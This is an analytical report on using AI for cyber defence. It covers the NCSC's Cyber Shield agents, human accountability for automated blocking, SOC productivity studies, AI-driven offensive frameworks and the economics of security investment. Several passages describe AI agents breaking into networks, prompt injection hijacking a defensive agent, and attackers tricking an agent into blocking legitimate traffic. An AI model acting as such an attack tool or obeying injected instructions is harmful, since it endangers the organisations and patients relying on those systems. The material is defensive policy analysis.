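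This part of the argument is weaker for some kinds of defence than for others. A defender looking for vulnerabilities gets the same clear signal as an attacker, because both can see when a program crashes, and defensive AI has advanced fastest in this area. Defenders can also create signals. A company can set up an account for an employee who doesn't exist and treat any attempt to log in to it as an intrusion, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. Cyber Shield's red agents would provide another signal by testing whether the blue agents' repairs keep them out, although a red agent that fails to get in may have missed a way in.

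Chismon also argues that defenders can break the live systems they work on. A failed attack usually has few consequences for the attacker, but a bad patch can take down the connection that staff use to work from home, and a badly chosen firewall rule can stop a business from operating. In July 2024, with no attacker or AI agent involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

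Chismon argues that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, because mistakes are so damaging and success is so hard to measure. If a botched defence took down the company's IT, he adds, some board members would consider it hardly better than an attack, though they would at least have someone to blame.

Fear of blame could also make staff more cautious than is good for the company. An outage caused by a security agent is easier to notice than a break-in it prevented, so a manager might refuse to let an agent act alone even if it would do more good than harm on average.

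Chismon recommends that, for now, defenders start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and improve their ordinary security. According to Martin, Chismon regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved research problem. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book.

His description of the attacker fits criminals better than governments. A state that attacks a foreign power grid may also have political problems to consider, such as who else will lose electricity and whether the other side will retaliate. Russia's NotPetya attack, for example, spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine.

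### Five tests for blocking a connection

The post also gives defenders five tests for judging how risky it is to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Taken in their ordinary senses, these can be applied to a case where a hospital computer starts sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address abroad at two in the morning. A thief may be copying patient records, or a supplier may have started a new backup service. A blue agent can cut the connection immediately or wake someone up.

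| Test | If it is an office laptop | If it is the laboratory's results system |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many people and machines a block affects | One employee, who is asleep | Every ward waiting for a result |
| Impact: what stops working | An overnight upload | Delivery of blood test results |
| Criticality: how much depends on the system | Little | Patients' treatment |
| Predictability: how well the agent can foresee the effects | Well, because the hospital has hundreds of similar laptops | Badly, because nobody has a full list of what uses the connection |
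| Reversibility: whether staff can undo the effects | Yes, in the morning | They can restore the connection but not the lost treatment time |

The agent should block the laptop and call someone about the laboratory. Reversibility is the easiest test to get wrong, because lifting a block takes seconds in both cases, but the harm the block did in the laboratory may be permanent.

All five tests concern the harm an agent might do by acting. The hospital also has to consider what a thief could do while everyone waits. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real and L the loss from a successful theft. Let s be the share of that loss that would occur before a person could respond, and C the cost of cutting off a legitimate connection. On average, acting at once is better than waiting for a person if:

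q × s × L > (1 − q) × C

Even a very good agent will often face a low q, because real attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 alerts in a week are real, and the agent correctly judges 99% of the real alerts and 99% of the false ones. It will flag about 10 real alerts and 100 false ones, so only 9% of the alerts it flags will be real.

Suppose a theft would cost the hospital £1 million, and half of that loss would occur before a person could respond. Acting at once would save £45,000 on average. If wrongly blocking the laptop costs £2,000, the average cost of acting is about £1,800, so the agent should block it. If wrongly cutting off the laboratory costs £500,000, the average cost is £455,000, so the agent should wait for a person. These amounts are invented, but they show why the same alarm can justify different responses.

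Faster attackers would not change the decision about the laboratory, because acting at once would save only £90,000 even if the thief could do all the damage before anyone woke up. The decision would change if the alarms were more reliable. For example, an alarm triggered by someone using a fake account to get into the laboratory system might be real nine times out of ten. Acting at once would then save £450,000 on average, at an average cost of £50,000.

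An attacker who knows how the agent makes decisions can also exploit it. Someone who wanted to disrupt the hospital could make the laboratory's ordinary traffic look like theft so that the agent cuts it off. At the scale of Cyber Shield, a mistake or a trick like this could affect the whole country. Protective DNS can already block addresses nationally because it relies on lists of known malicious addresses and the NCSC can remove any that were listed by mistake.

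### What AI already does for security analysts

The teams in security operations centres (SOCs), who watch an organisation's networks and deal with alerts, have used machine learning for more than a decade. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that every SOC provider he knows of now uses generative AI in some way.

Official advice encourages this. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, joint guidance published by New Zealand's NCSC in August 2026, covers the whole process from planning to recovery after an attack. It recommends using AI for analysis, setting priorities and helping people make decisions.

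Analysts seem to use AI in much the same way. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. Most were requests to explain technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve a piece of writing. The analysts generally made the important decisions themselves.

Controlled studies suggest that this kind of help makes people faster. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had 148 analysts investigate simulated alerts, some with an AI agent and some without. Those with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, commissioned the study.

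Microsoft ran two earlier randomised trials of its own assistant, Security Copilot, each with about 150 people. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Microsoft Security Copilot* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2023) found that novices were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with the assistant. In a follow-up, experienced professionals were 22% faster with it but only 7% more accurate. AI may therefore help most where skilled staff are scarce.

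Simulated incidents leave out much of what slows real ones. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, used records from live operations and found that organisations adopting the assistant resolved incidents about 30% faster on average. They acknowledged that they could not prove the assistant was the cause, since organisations that buy new tools may be improving in other ways. Bono and his co-authors also worked for Microsoft. Every estimate of the speed gain here therefore comes from a company that sells the tools or from a study that such a company paid for, and none measures whether analysts stopped more break-ins.

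Hutchins thinks most of the delay comes from steps other than checking alerts. He cites CrowdStrike's estimate that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. To stop them before they spread, an organisation has to check the alert, declare an incident, agree on a response and carry it out within that time. If checking takes 20 minutes and the other steps take two hours, an AI that checks instantly cuts the total from 140 minutes to 120, which still gives the average intruder enough time to spread.

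Some of that delay comes from the caution Chismon describes. Hutchins says companies often leave stolen accounts active because locking them would disrupt their legitimate users. But he also thinks companies hesitate over alerts that leave little room for doubt. Software that copies stored passwords out of a computer's memory is almost always malicious, and many organisations still put the alert in a queue with all the others. With q that high, an automatic response would often be the better choice by the hospital's calculation, and an ordinary rule could trigger it without AI.

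### Which side experts expect to gain

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of CSET compared attackers and defenders more broadly than Chismon did. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI might change them. Two of the arguments for attackers, that defenders need reliability and that they have more bureaucracy, are close to Chismon's. AI agents that watch a network all night would make the timing of an attack matter less, but attackers could still pick the organisation with the worst security.

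Defenders have advantages that could make automation safer. They design their own networks, so they can divide them into sections to limit the damage from a mistaken block. Their agents can also use internal records that an attacker lacks. Defenders outnumber attackers too, but this helps only if they share what they learn, as Cyber Shield's agents are supposed to do.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, by Guo, Potter and colleagues, found that AI had helped attackers more than defenders. The researchers also surveyed AI and security experts, most of whom expected attackers to keep gaining more but thought the gap would narrow. In the researchers' own tests, AI agents struggled to adapt their plans and to use specialised security tools. Both skills matter particularly for defence, which suggests one reason for the gap. Better models may remove these weaknesses, but they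 would not by themselves settle who should answer for an agent's mistake in a hospital.

Hutchins disagrees with the premise that AI has made attackers much faster. The time criminals need to spread through a network was already falling before ChatGPT came out, and he sees few of them using generative AI. He also points to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. He estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

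The estimate goes out of date quickly because it assumes 100 million tokens per attempt at Mythos Preview's prices. At the prices Anthropic set for Mythos 5.2 in November, the same number of tokens would cost $800 to $4,000. Even if the success rate didn't improve, a success would cost about $2,700 to $13,300. Criminals don't have approved access to that model, but they can run open-weight ones. In December the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Hutchins's other point, that most attacks still succeed against poor basic security, does not depend on the price of tokens.

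### Neglect, difficulty and the pressure to automate

Defensive AI may lag behind offensive AI because nobody will pay for it, or because it is hard to deploy safely even with funding. The second explanation seems to fit Cyber Shield better, since the government has provided money and the head of GCHQ publicly supports the project. The project mainly lacks a way to let agents change live systems without breaking them, which attackers mostly don't need.

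Money can slowly make defence easier to automate. A company needs somewhere realistic to test an agent before letting it act on a real hospital network. According to a UK government policy paper, young security companies often struggle to find such places, and to win government departments as early customers. Cyber Shield's £25 million fund could help with testing, and so could the regulatory sandbox the Treasury is considering, which would support companies in deploying agents in critical infrastructure. The policy paper also raises the questions of who is accountable for autonomous defence and what collateral damage it might do. Neither the fund nor the sandbox would settle the question of accountability.

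A company that doesn't want to spend money on security can also use the dangers of automation as an excuse, and never make the ordinary improvements Chismon recommends instead. Krell says he would have liked the government to announce Cyber Shield alongside funded plans to fix basic weaknesses in its own systems.

International rivalry has probably helped Cyber Shield get funding. Keast-Butler warned that Britain had a narrowing window to stay ahead of its adversaries, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". He had some reason to worry, since US export controls on Anthropic's models in June had shut out foreign users. But the best models for this work are American, and the NCSC wants leading AI companies as partners. Rivalry could slow Britain's defences if it led the country to insist on domestic products where foreign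 ones were better.

Competition between security companies seems more likely to push defenders into automating too early. Hutchins argues that vendors use the fear of attacks at "machine speed" to sell AI analysts, although attackers have automated much of their work for decades. Vendors can easily advertise a faster response, but buyers will find it much harder to learn how often a product blocks something it shouldn't, or whether it stops more attacks. Hutchins says some buyers choose a monitoring service mainly to satisfy their insurer.

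CrowdStrike's failure in 2024 shows how a concern for speed can cause trouble. The faulty update was of a type designed to deliver information about new threats quickly, and the company did not release it in stages. It introduced staged releases afterwards. Staging the update would have left some customers without the newest protection for a few hours, but it might have revealed the fault before millions of machines crashed.

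An agent with broad permissions adds the risk that an attacker will take control of it. The NCSC and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have warned organisations about prompt injection and about giving agents more access than they need, according to Information Security Buzz. The advice was to "learn to walk before you can run". A blue agent needs permission to close accounts and change firewalls, so an attacker who hijacked one could lock out the staff trying to stop the attack.

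The NCSC does not appear to be rushing. It set no timetable for the stages of Cyber Shield, and it published Chismon's warning about the system while building it. That could change after a serious attack, when ministers would want to be seen to act.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper about energy networks, recommends setting explicit thresholds at which an agent must hand a decision to a person, and keeping records that auditors can check. Officials could set these thresholds more carefully before an emergency than during one. Stan points out that the Treasury did not say in its October announcement how far Cyber Shield's agents would be allowed to act without human oversight.

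## Organisations with old software and small security budgets

The NCSC's advice to improve ordinary security is hardest to follow for organisations whose security has always been weak. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", a group that includes small firms, schools, clinics and some very large companies. They run old software, install patches late and have too few security staff, or none. Like Zhuo and colleagues, Murphy and Stone argue that the cost of skilled attackers' labour once protected these organisations and that AI is removing this protection.

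Organisations with old software and small security budgets are common. According to UK government figures from 2025, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

### Why attackers left them alone

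A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack if the expected takings exceed the cost:

p × G > C

Here p is the chance of success, G is what a successful attack brings in, and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a small accountancy firm would pay a ransom of £20,000, and an attack on it has a one-in-ten chance of working, so the expected takings are £2,000. If the attack takes five days for a skilled criminal whose time is worth £600 a day, it costs £3,000 and isn't worth doing.

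Now suppose an AI agent can make the same attempt for £100 of computing and £75 worth of a person's time. The attack costs £175 and makes an average profit of £1,825. It would still be profitable if the agent succeeded only one time in fifty, much less often than the human. At the original odds, the smallest ransom worth pursuing drops from £30,000 to £1,750. These figures are invented, but they show how a firm can become a target even though its security is no worse than before.

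Labour also limited the number of attacks. A criminal who spends five days on each firm and works 220 days a year can target only 44, even if attacking more would be profitable. Murphy and Stone add that trained people were scarce partly because legitimate software jobs pay well. An AI agent largely removes this limit because its owner can run many copies at once.

Murphy and Stone's third reason why there have been few attacks is that hackers fear arrest. Investigators often identify hackers by the code they reuse or the hours they work, and an AI agent leaves fewer personal traces, so they expect more people to take the risk. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because criminals still have to collect and spend the money, which police can also trace.

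An attack can do far more damage than the attacker's profit suggests. WannaCry earned only about $250,000 in ransoms but cost its victims more than $4 billion. Some attackers don't want money. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a French government statement about an attack on the night of 11 October 2026. The attack hit refrigeration controllers in more than 700 large shops, started fires and spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For a state that wants disruption, G is the damage itself, so even a business with nothing worth stealing can be a target.

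### What the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026

Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025, when they had little evidence of AI agents attacking real companies. Their argument implies more attacks, at lower cost, on organisations that attackers used to skip. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described something close to this. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen the increase across several sectors since September.

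The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which give a language model a set of hacking tools and let it attack a target by itself. Security testers originally built such frameworks to check their own side's defences. Attackers run them on cheap open-weight models, or on closed models they access through illegal resellers. The most prominent was Artex. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it, and it reportedly played a part in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

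In a typical incident, the agent tries to break into an organisation's internet-facing services one after another. Some services go down under the strain. In other cases the agent gets in, and it or a human attacker then explores the network. According to the NCSC passage that Whitehouse quotes, none of the weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but attackers could now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply. An agent can find a forgotten password key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In mid-November, Whitehouse called this kind of activity "the new normal" for the internet.

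This is good evidence that attacks have become cheaper, but weaker evidence about who suffers from them. Martin does not say how many incidents there were or how many of the victims were small, and the European Commission was worth attacking long before AI. Confirming the whole argument would require evidence that attacks have risen faster among organisations that attackers used to ignore.

The agents also try so many things that a defender who is watching can easily notice them, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. This visibility helps a bank with analysts on duty all night, but not a dental practice with nobody watching.

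Murphy and Stone's second claim is less well supported so far. They say catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough, because AI lets attackers turn a newly announced vulnerability into an exploit faster and find similar ones nearby. In summer 2025, Microsoft patched a vulnerability in SharePoint, its file-sharing product for organisations. Days later, Chinese state hackers began using a similar one that had no patch, so even customers who had updated at once were exposed. But the NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw in the autumn. For now, most organisations would gain a lot from doing what security staff have recommended for years.

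These remedies are familiar, but many organisations haven't adopted them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release from the same month, blamed "tech on the cheap". Economists explain more exactly why a well-run business might choose it.

### How much a firm has reason to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model in 2002, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it for managers. A firm faces a probability v that someone will break into a set of its data, and would lose L if they did. If it spends z on extra security, the probability falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to make this as large as possible:

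[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is what it costs. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each additional pound reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending reduces it to zero. For two broad families of the function S, they proved that the best amount never exceeds

v × L / e

where e is about 2.718. A firm should therefore spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. Mathematicians have since extended the result to many other functions, and other researchers have found cases where it fails. The 37% is a ceiling, so the right amount may be far lower.

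Take an online shop with a 20% chance of a breach in a year, which would cost it £500,000. Its expected loss is £100,000 and the ceiling is about £36,800. Suppose the chance of a breach falls with spending like this:

20% / (1 + z / £20,000)

The first £20,000 halves the risk to 10%, the next £20,000 brings it to 6.7%, and so on. The shop does best by spending about £24,700, which leaves a risk of 8.9%. Beyond that, each extra pound prevents less than a pound of the shop's own losses.

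But a breach would also hurt the shop's customers. If thieves used the stolen card details and addresses for fraud, customers might lose £1.5 million in money and time. L includes only the firm's own losses, so it would include none of that £1.5 million unless customers could sue, regulators imposed a fine or shoppers went elsewhere. If L included everyone's losses, it would be £2 million, the ceiling would be about £147,000 and the best amount to spend would be about £69,400, which would cut the risk to 4.5%. The shop stops at £24,700 because spending another pound would save it only one pound, even though it would also save its customers three pounds.

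The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also concluded that private companies may rationally spend too little on security because others bear some of the losses.

Under the same model, a firm that expects attackers to ignore it might spend nothing. If the shop's managers put the chance of a breach at 4% instead of 20%, the expected loss is £20,000, and even the first pound spent on security saves only about a pound. That estimate may have been right a few years ago. If cheap agents have since raised the true figure to 20% and the managers haven't noticed, the shop is now spending too little on security to serve its own interests, as well as its customers'.

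A firm with old software may do better to spend its security budget on a moderately weak system than on its weakest one, if a modest sum would barely make the weakest more secure. It could then deal with the weakest system in another way, such as taking it off the network.

### Equifax and the limits of the economic explanation

Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, lost the records of about 148 million people in 2017. In March that year, the project behind Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a severe vulnerability. The US government alerted Equifax, and its staff patched the vulnerable systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers got in through it in May, and Equifax did not shut the application down until the end of July.

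Equifax later agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 for each person affected. Most of them could not take their business elsewhere, because Equifax sells mainly to lenders and other companies that want to check on people.

Yet Equifax was a large firm that knew of the danger. A competitor, Experian, had suffered a similar breach a few years before. Equifax's own auditors had found eight failings in how it handled patches and recommended automatic patching and a full list of its software, but the company did not finish that work before its own breach. It had split responsibility for security between two executives whose teams communicated badly, and it relied on employees to remember which programs ran where. A bigger budget would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

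AI might have helped companies keep an up-to-date list of their machines and programs, since software can compile one from network traffic and system logs. Murphy and Stone caution that every company's network is different, so each company has to pay to fit such a tool to its own. They are more hopeful about AI that checks new code for vulnerabilities, because programmers everywhere want better coding tools and competition to supply them is already lowering prices. Companies with weak security benefit from that competition without taking part in it. However, most of the code they run was written years ago, and when Murphy and Stone were writing, AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

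### What competition adds

The Gordon–Loeb argument does not depend on competition, because a monopoly would also leave its customers' losses out when calculating how much to spend on security. Competition makes it harder for a firm to spend more than that calculation justifies.

Suppose the owner of the online shop cares about her customers and wants to spend the full £69,400 on security, which is £44,700 more than her rivals spend. If she sells 50,000 orders a year, the extra spending adds 89p to the cost of each. Shoppers can see the price but not the security, so they drift towards a shop that charges 89p less. A monopolist could absorb the cost or pass it on, but a shop with thin margins may have to cut its security spending to keep its customers. This can happen without anyone being careless or choosing attack over defence.

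Competition can instead encourage better security when buyers can judge how secure a product is. Murphy and Stone advise companies to check a software supplier's history of breaches and how often it issues patches before signing a contract. A good record would then help a supplier win business. This works only if customers can find out about breaches, but suppliers have an obvious reason to keep quiet about them.

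Cloud computing already gives small firms some of this benefit. CSIS suggests that they may be getting safer as they move data to large providers, which must satisfy demanding corporate customers and protect everyone to the same standard. The connection between the firm and the cloud remains a weak point, because an attacker with a stolen password can still get into the account. Physical equipment, such as a town's water pumps, cannot be moved to the cloud.

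Many companies wait for an attack before spending on security, which also becomes riskier when many others do the same. A firm breached on its own can hire specialists to clean up and rebuild, but if thousands are breached in the same year, they will bid against each other for the same few specialists, and the firms with the smallest budgets will lose out. Even for firms that hire specialists, replacing old systems can take years.

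### An attacker who responds

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, but real attackers adapt to the defences they meet. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which both sides invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger against any target and also makes the defender's AI less effective. If a company gets good at detecting intruders, for example, attackers work on evasion, and if it gets good at sorting alerts, they flood it with false ones.

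In Bono's notation, a and d are how heavily the attacker and the defender use AI, and q₀ is the chance of a breach before either does. The function h(a) gives the strength of attacks and δ(a) the effectiveness of the defender's AI, which falls as a rises. Finally, s measures how much useful information about threats the defender has. The chance of a breach is:

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a) × d × s)]

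Bono then defines R as the attacker's marginal gain from AI divided by the defender's. In other words, R compares how much a small increase in a would raise the chance of a breach with how much an equally small increase in d would lower it. Above 1, the next step does more for the attacker. It works out as:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds) / [h(a)δ(a)s] + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a)

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change. The first term comes from stronger attacks. The second comes from wearing down the defender's AI, and it is zero if the defender has none to wear down.

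For example, let h(a) = √(1 + a), δ(a) = 1/(1 + a), s = 1 and q₀ = 0.2. Before either side uses AI, the first term is 0.5 and the second is zero, so R is 0.5. At a = 1 and d = 2, attacks are 1.41 times as strong and the defender's AI is half as effective. Both terms then equal 1, so R is 2.

| Who uses AI | a | d | Chance of a breach | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Attacker only | 1 | 0 | 26% | 0.5 |
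| Defender only | 0 | 2 | 8% | 3.5 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 15% | 2 |

The chance of a breach has fallen from 20% to about 15%, even though R has moved against the defender, from 0.5 to 2. If only the attacker had invested, the chance would have been 26%. R describes only the next step, while the breach figures reflect everything both sides have done so far. R also doesn't account for prices. At R = 2, the defender still gets more for its money if a unit of defence costs less than half as much as a unit of attack.

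The third row shows why the race starts. An attacker gains more from first using AI against a company that has invested heavily, because there is more defence to undermine. The attacker's response nearly doubles the risk, from 8% to 15%. Even so, a defender who planned on 8% would be much better off than one who did nothing.

The model becomes more useful when an organisation has several places to defend, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Call the number of these N. Suppose a fixed team of analysts divides its attention equally among them, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how far a warning in one place helps detection in the others. At the start of the race:

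R = αN / (δ₀s × [1 + γ(N − 1)])

where α and δ₀ are the starting strengths of the attacker's and the defender's AI, 0.5 and 1 in this example. With ten places to defend and no sharing between them, R is 5. If γ is just 0.1, R drops to 2.6. If γ is 1, R is 0.5, exactly as if there were only one place to defend. A company whose email filter and login system never exchange information is therefore giving up a lot, and even a partial link between them would help.

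These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real company. The model assumes the ten places are identical and leaves out the cost of linking them. The benefit is also smaller if automated systems can watch each new place without taking attention away from the others.

### Private defence and shared information

Bono then considers an attacker who can choose among many organisations. Suppose a skilled criminal has time to attack only one of two similar shops. A breach would cost the victim £100,000, so each shop has an expected loss of £50,000. If the first shop spends £5,000 on becoming slightly harder to break into, the criminal goes to the second. The first shop's expected loss has moved to the second shop, and the £5,000 has prevented no crime. The second shop now has a reason to spend £6,000 to send the criminal back to the first.

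Sharing information has the opposite effect, because a shop that reports the signs of an attack helps every other shop to recognise it. The reporting shop gets only a small part of the benefit, so each would prefer that the others did the reporting. Bono concludes that organisations spend too much on private defence and too little on shared information about threats, and that society would gain by moving money from the first to the second.

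Bono calls this last step a conjecture. He proves his results for a single defender and has not derived this step from a model with many defenders. He argues for it by analogy and by ordinary economic reasoning about goods that everyone can use. He also worked on Microsoft's Security Copilot studies, and Microsoft is one of the few companies large enough to collect warnings from very many customers.

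The claim about overspending seems to conflict with the Gordon–Loeb argument that firms spend too little. Which of them applies depends on the attacker. The criminal in the example only has time to attack one of the two shops. An AI agent can attack both, so the first shop's £5,000 no longer diverts the attack to its neighbour, and any breach it prevents is a real saving. The cheap, exhaustive attacks that the NCSC describes are much closer to the AI agent's. Overspending is more plausible among large banks, which skilled human teams choose carefully as targets. For a small firm with old software, the danger is nearly always spending too little.

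The case for sharing survives either way, and is probably stronger when the same agent is trying the same weaknesses at thousands of organisations.

### Paying for defence where it is weakest

Governments could subsidise security for organisations that underspend on it. In the online shop example, customers bear three-quarters of the total loss. If the government paid three-quarters of the security bill, the shop would choose to spend the full £69,400. Its own share would be about £17,400, less than the £24,700 it pays now, and the government would pay about £52,000. Total security spending would rise by £44,700, and expected losses would fall by about £89,000. A real government would not know the right percentage and would pay for some security that firms would have bought anyway.

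Subsidies make the most sense for hospitals and utilities. Many of them have no rival to undercut them, but they have little money, and a large fine would reduce patient care or raise household bills. CSIS wants Congress to fund help for local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. It thinks utilities will also need expertise and some pressure, because much of their equipment is old and needs solutions tailored to each site.

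The form of the subsidy matters too. Free software from the AI Cyber Challenge attracted very few infrastructure operators, and a utility with one technician has nobody to run another tool. Murphy and Stone's proposal that governments provide security audits or pay part of their cost suits such organisations better, because a specialist would visit and tell them what to fix first. The subsidy would also need to pay for the fixes.

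### Making it worthwhile to share warnings

Companies that report attacks face much the same legal risks as those that submit vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. The American law that limits these risks expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

CSIS proposes a national system for tracking breaches. CISA would design it, and a new federally funded research centre would anonymise companies' reports, sort them consistently and publish trends every quarter. Anonymity would make companies more willing to report. Buyers could see from the trends which products attackers keep getting into, so the online shop's suppliers would have a reason to compete on security even if the shop never read a report.

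Shared data helps only organisations that can act on it, and a small firm won't study lists of suspicious addresses. The firm benefits when someone else builds the warnings into a service it already uses, as the NCSC does with Protective DNS. Large security companies do something similar for their own customers. But they compete on how much they know about attackers, so each has a reason to keep its best information from the others. Competition therefore gives each company's customers good protection but leaves information about attacks across the economy split between companies.

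### Making firms and manufacturers bear more of the loss

Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that lost their data because it failed to take reasonable precautions, with minimum standards set in law. California already allows some such lawsuits. If the online shop had to compensate its customers in full, it would include their £1.5 million in its calculation and spend the £69,400 without a subsidy. Its rivals would face the same liability, so it would no longer lose business by protecting its customers.

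The threat works best on large companies, which have lawyers to advise them about it. A small shop may never have heard of the law, and it might go bankrupt long before it paid £1.5 million. Customers may also struggle to prove which of several breaches led to a fraud.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the makers of software and connected devices instead of on the organisations that use them. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to design products securely and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The heaviest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

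Starting with manufacturers makes sense because, as with wolfSSL, a device's owner often can't install a fix until the manufacturer supplies it. After Heartbleed, a 2014 vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, owners of industrial controllers and network firewalls waited weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their software. Under the Act, manufacturers that are still in business will have to deal with vulnerabilities in the components they use.

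The Act also deals with the 89p problem, at least among manufacturers. Every company that sells a covered product in the EU will have to pay for updates. If the authorities catch those that cheat, a company that updates its products properly should not lose sales to a cheaper rival that stops after a year.

The Act will do much less for software that is already old. Apart from the reporting duty, it generally does not apply to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027, unless the maker changes them substantially afterwards. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules. A factory that bought a control system in 2020 and plans to keep it for 20 years could still be running it in 2040 without any new patches.
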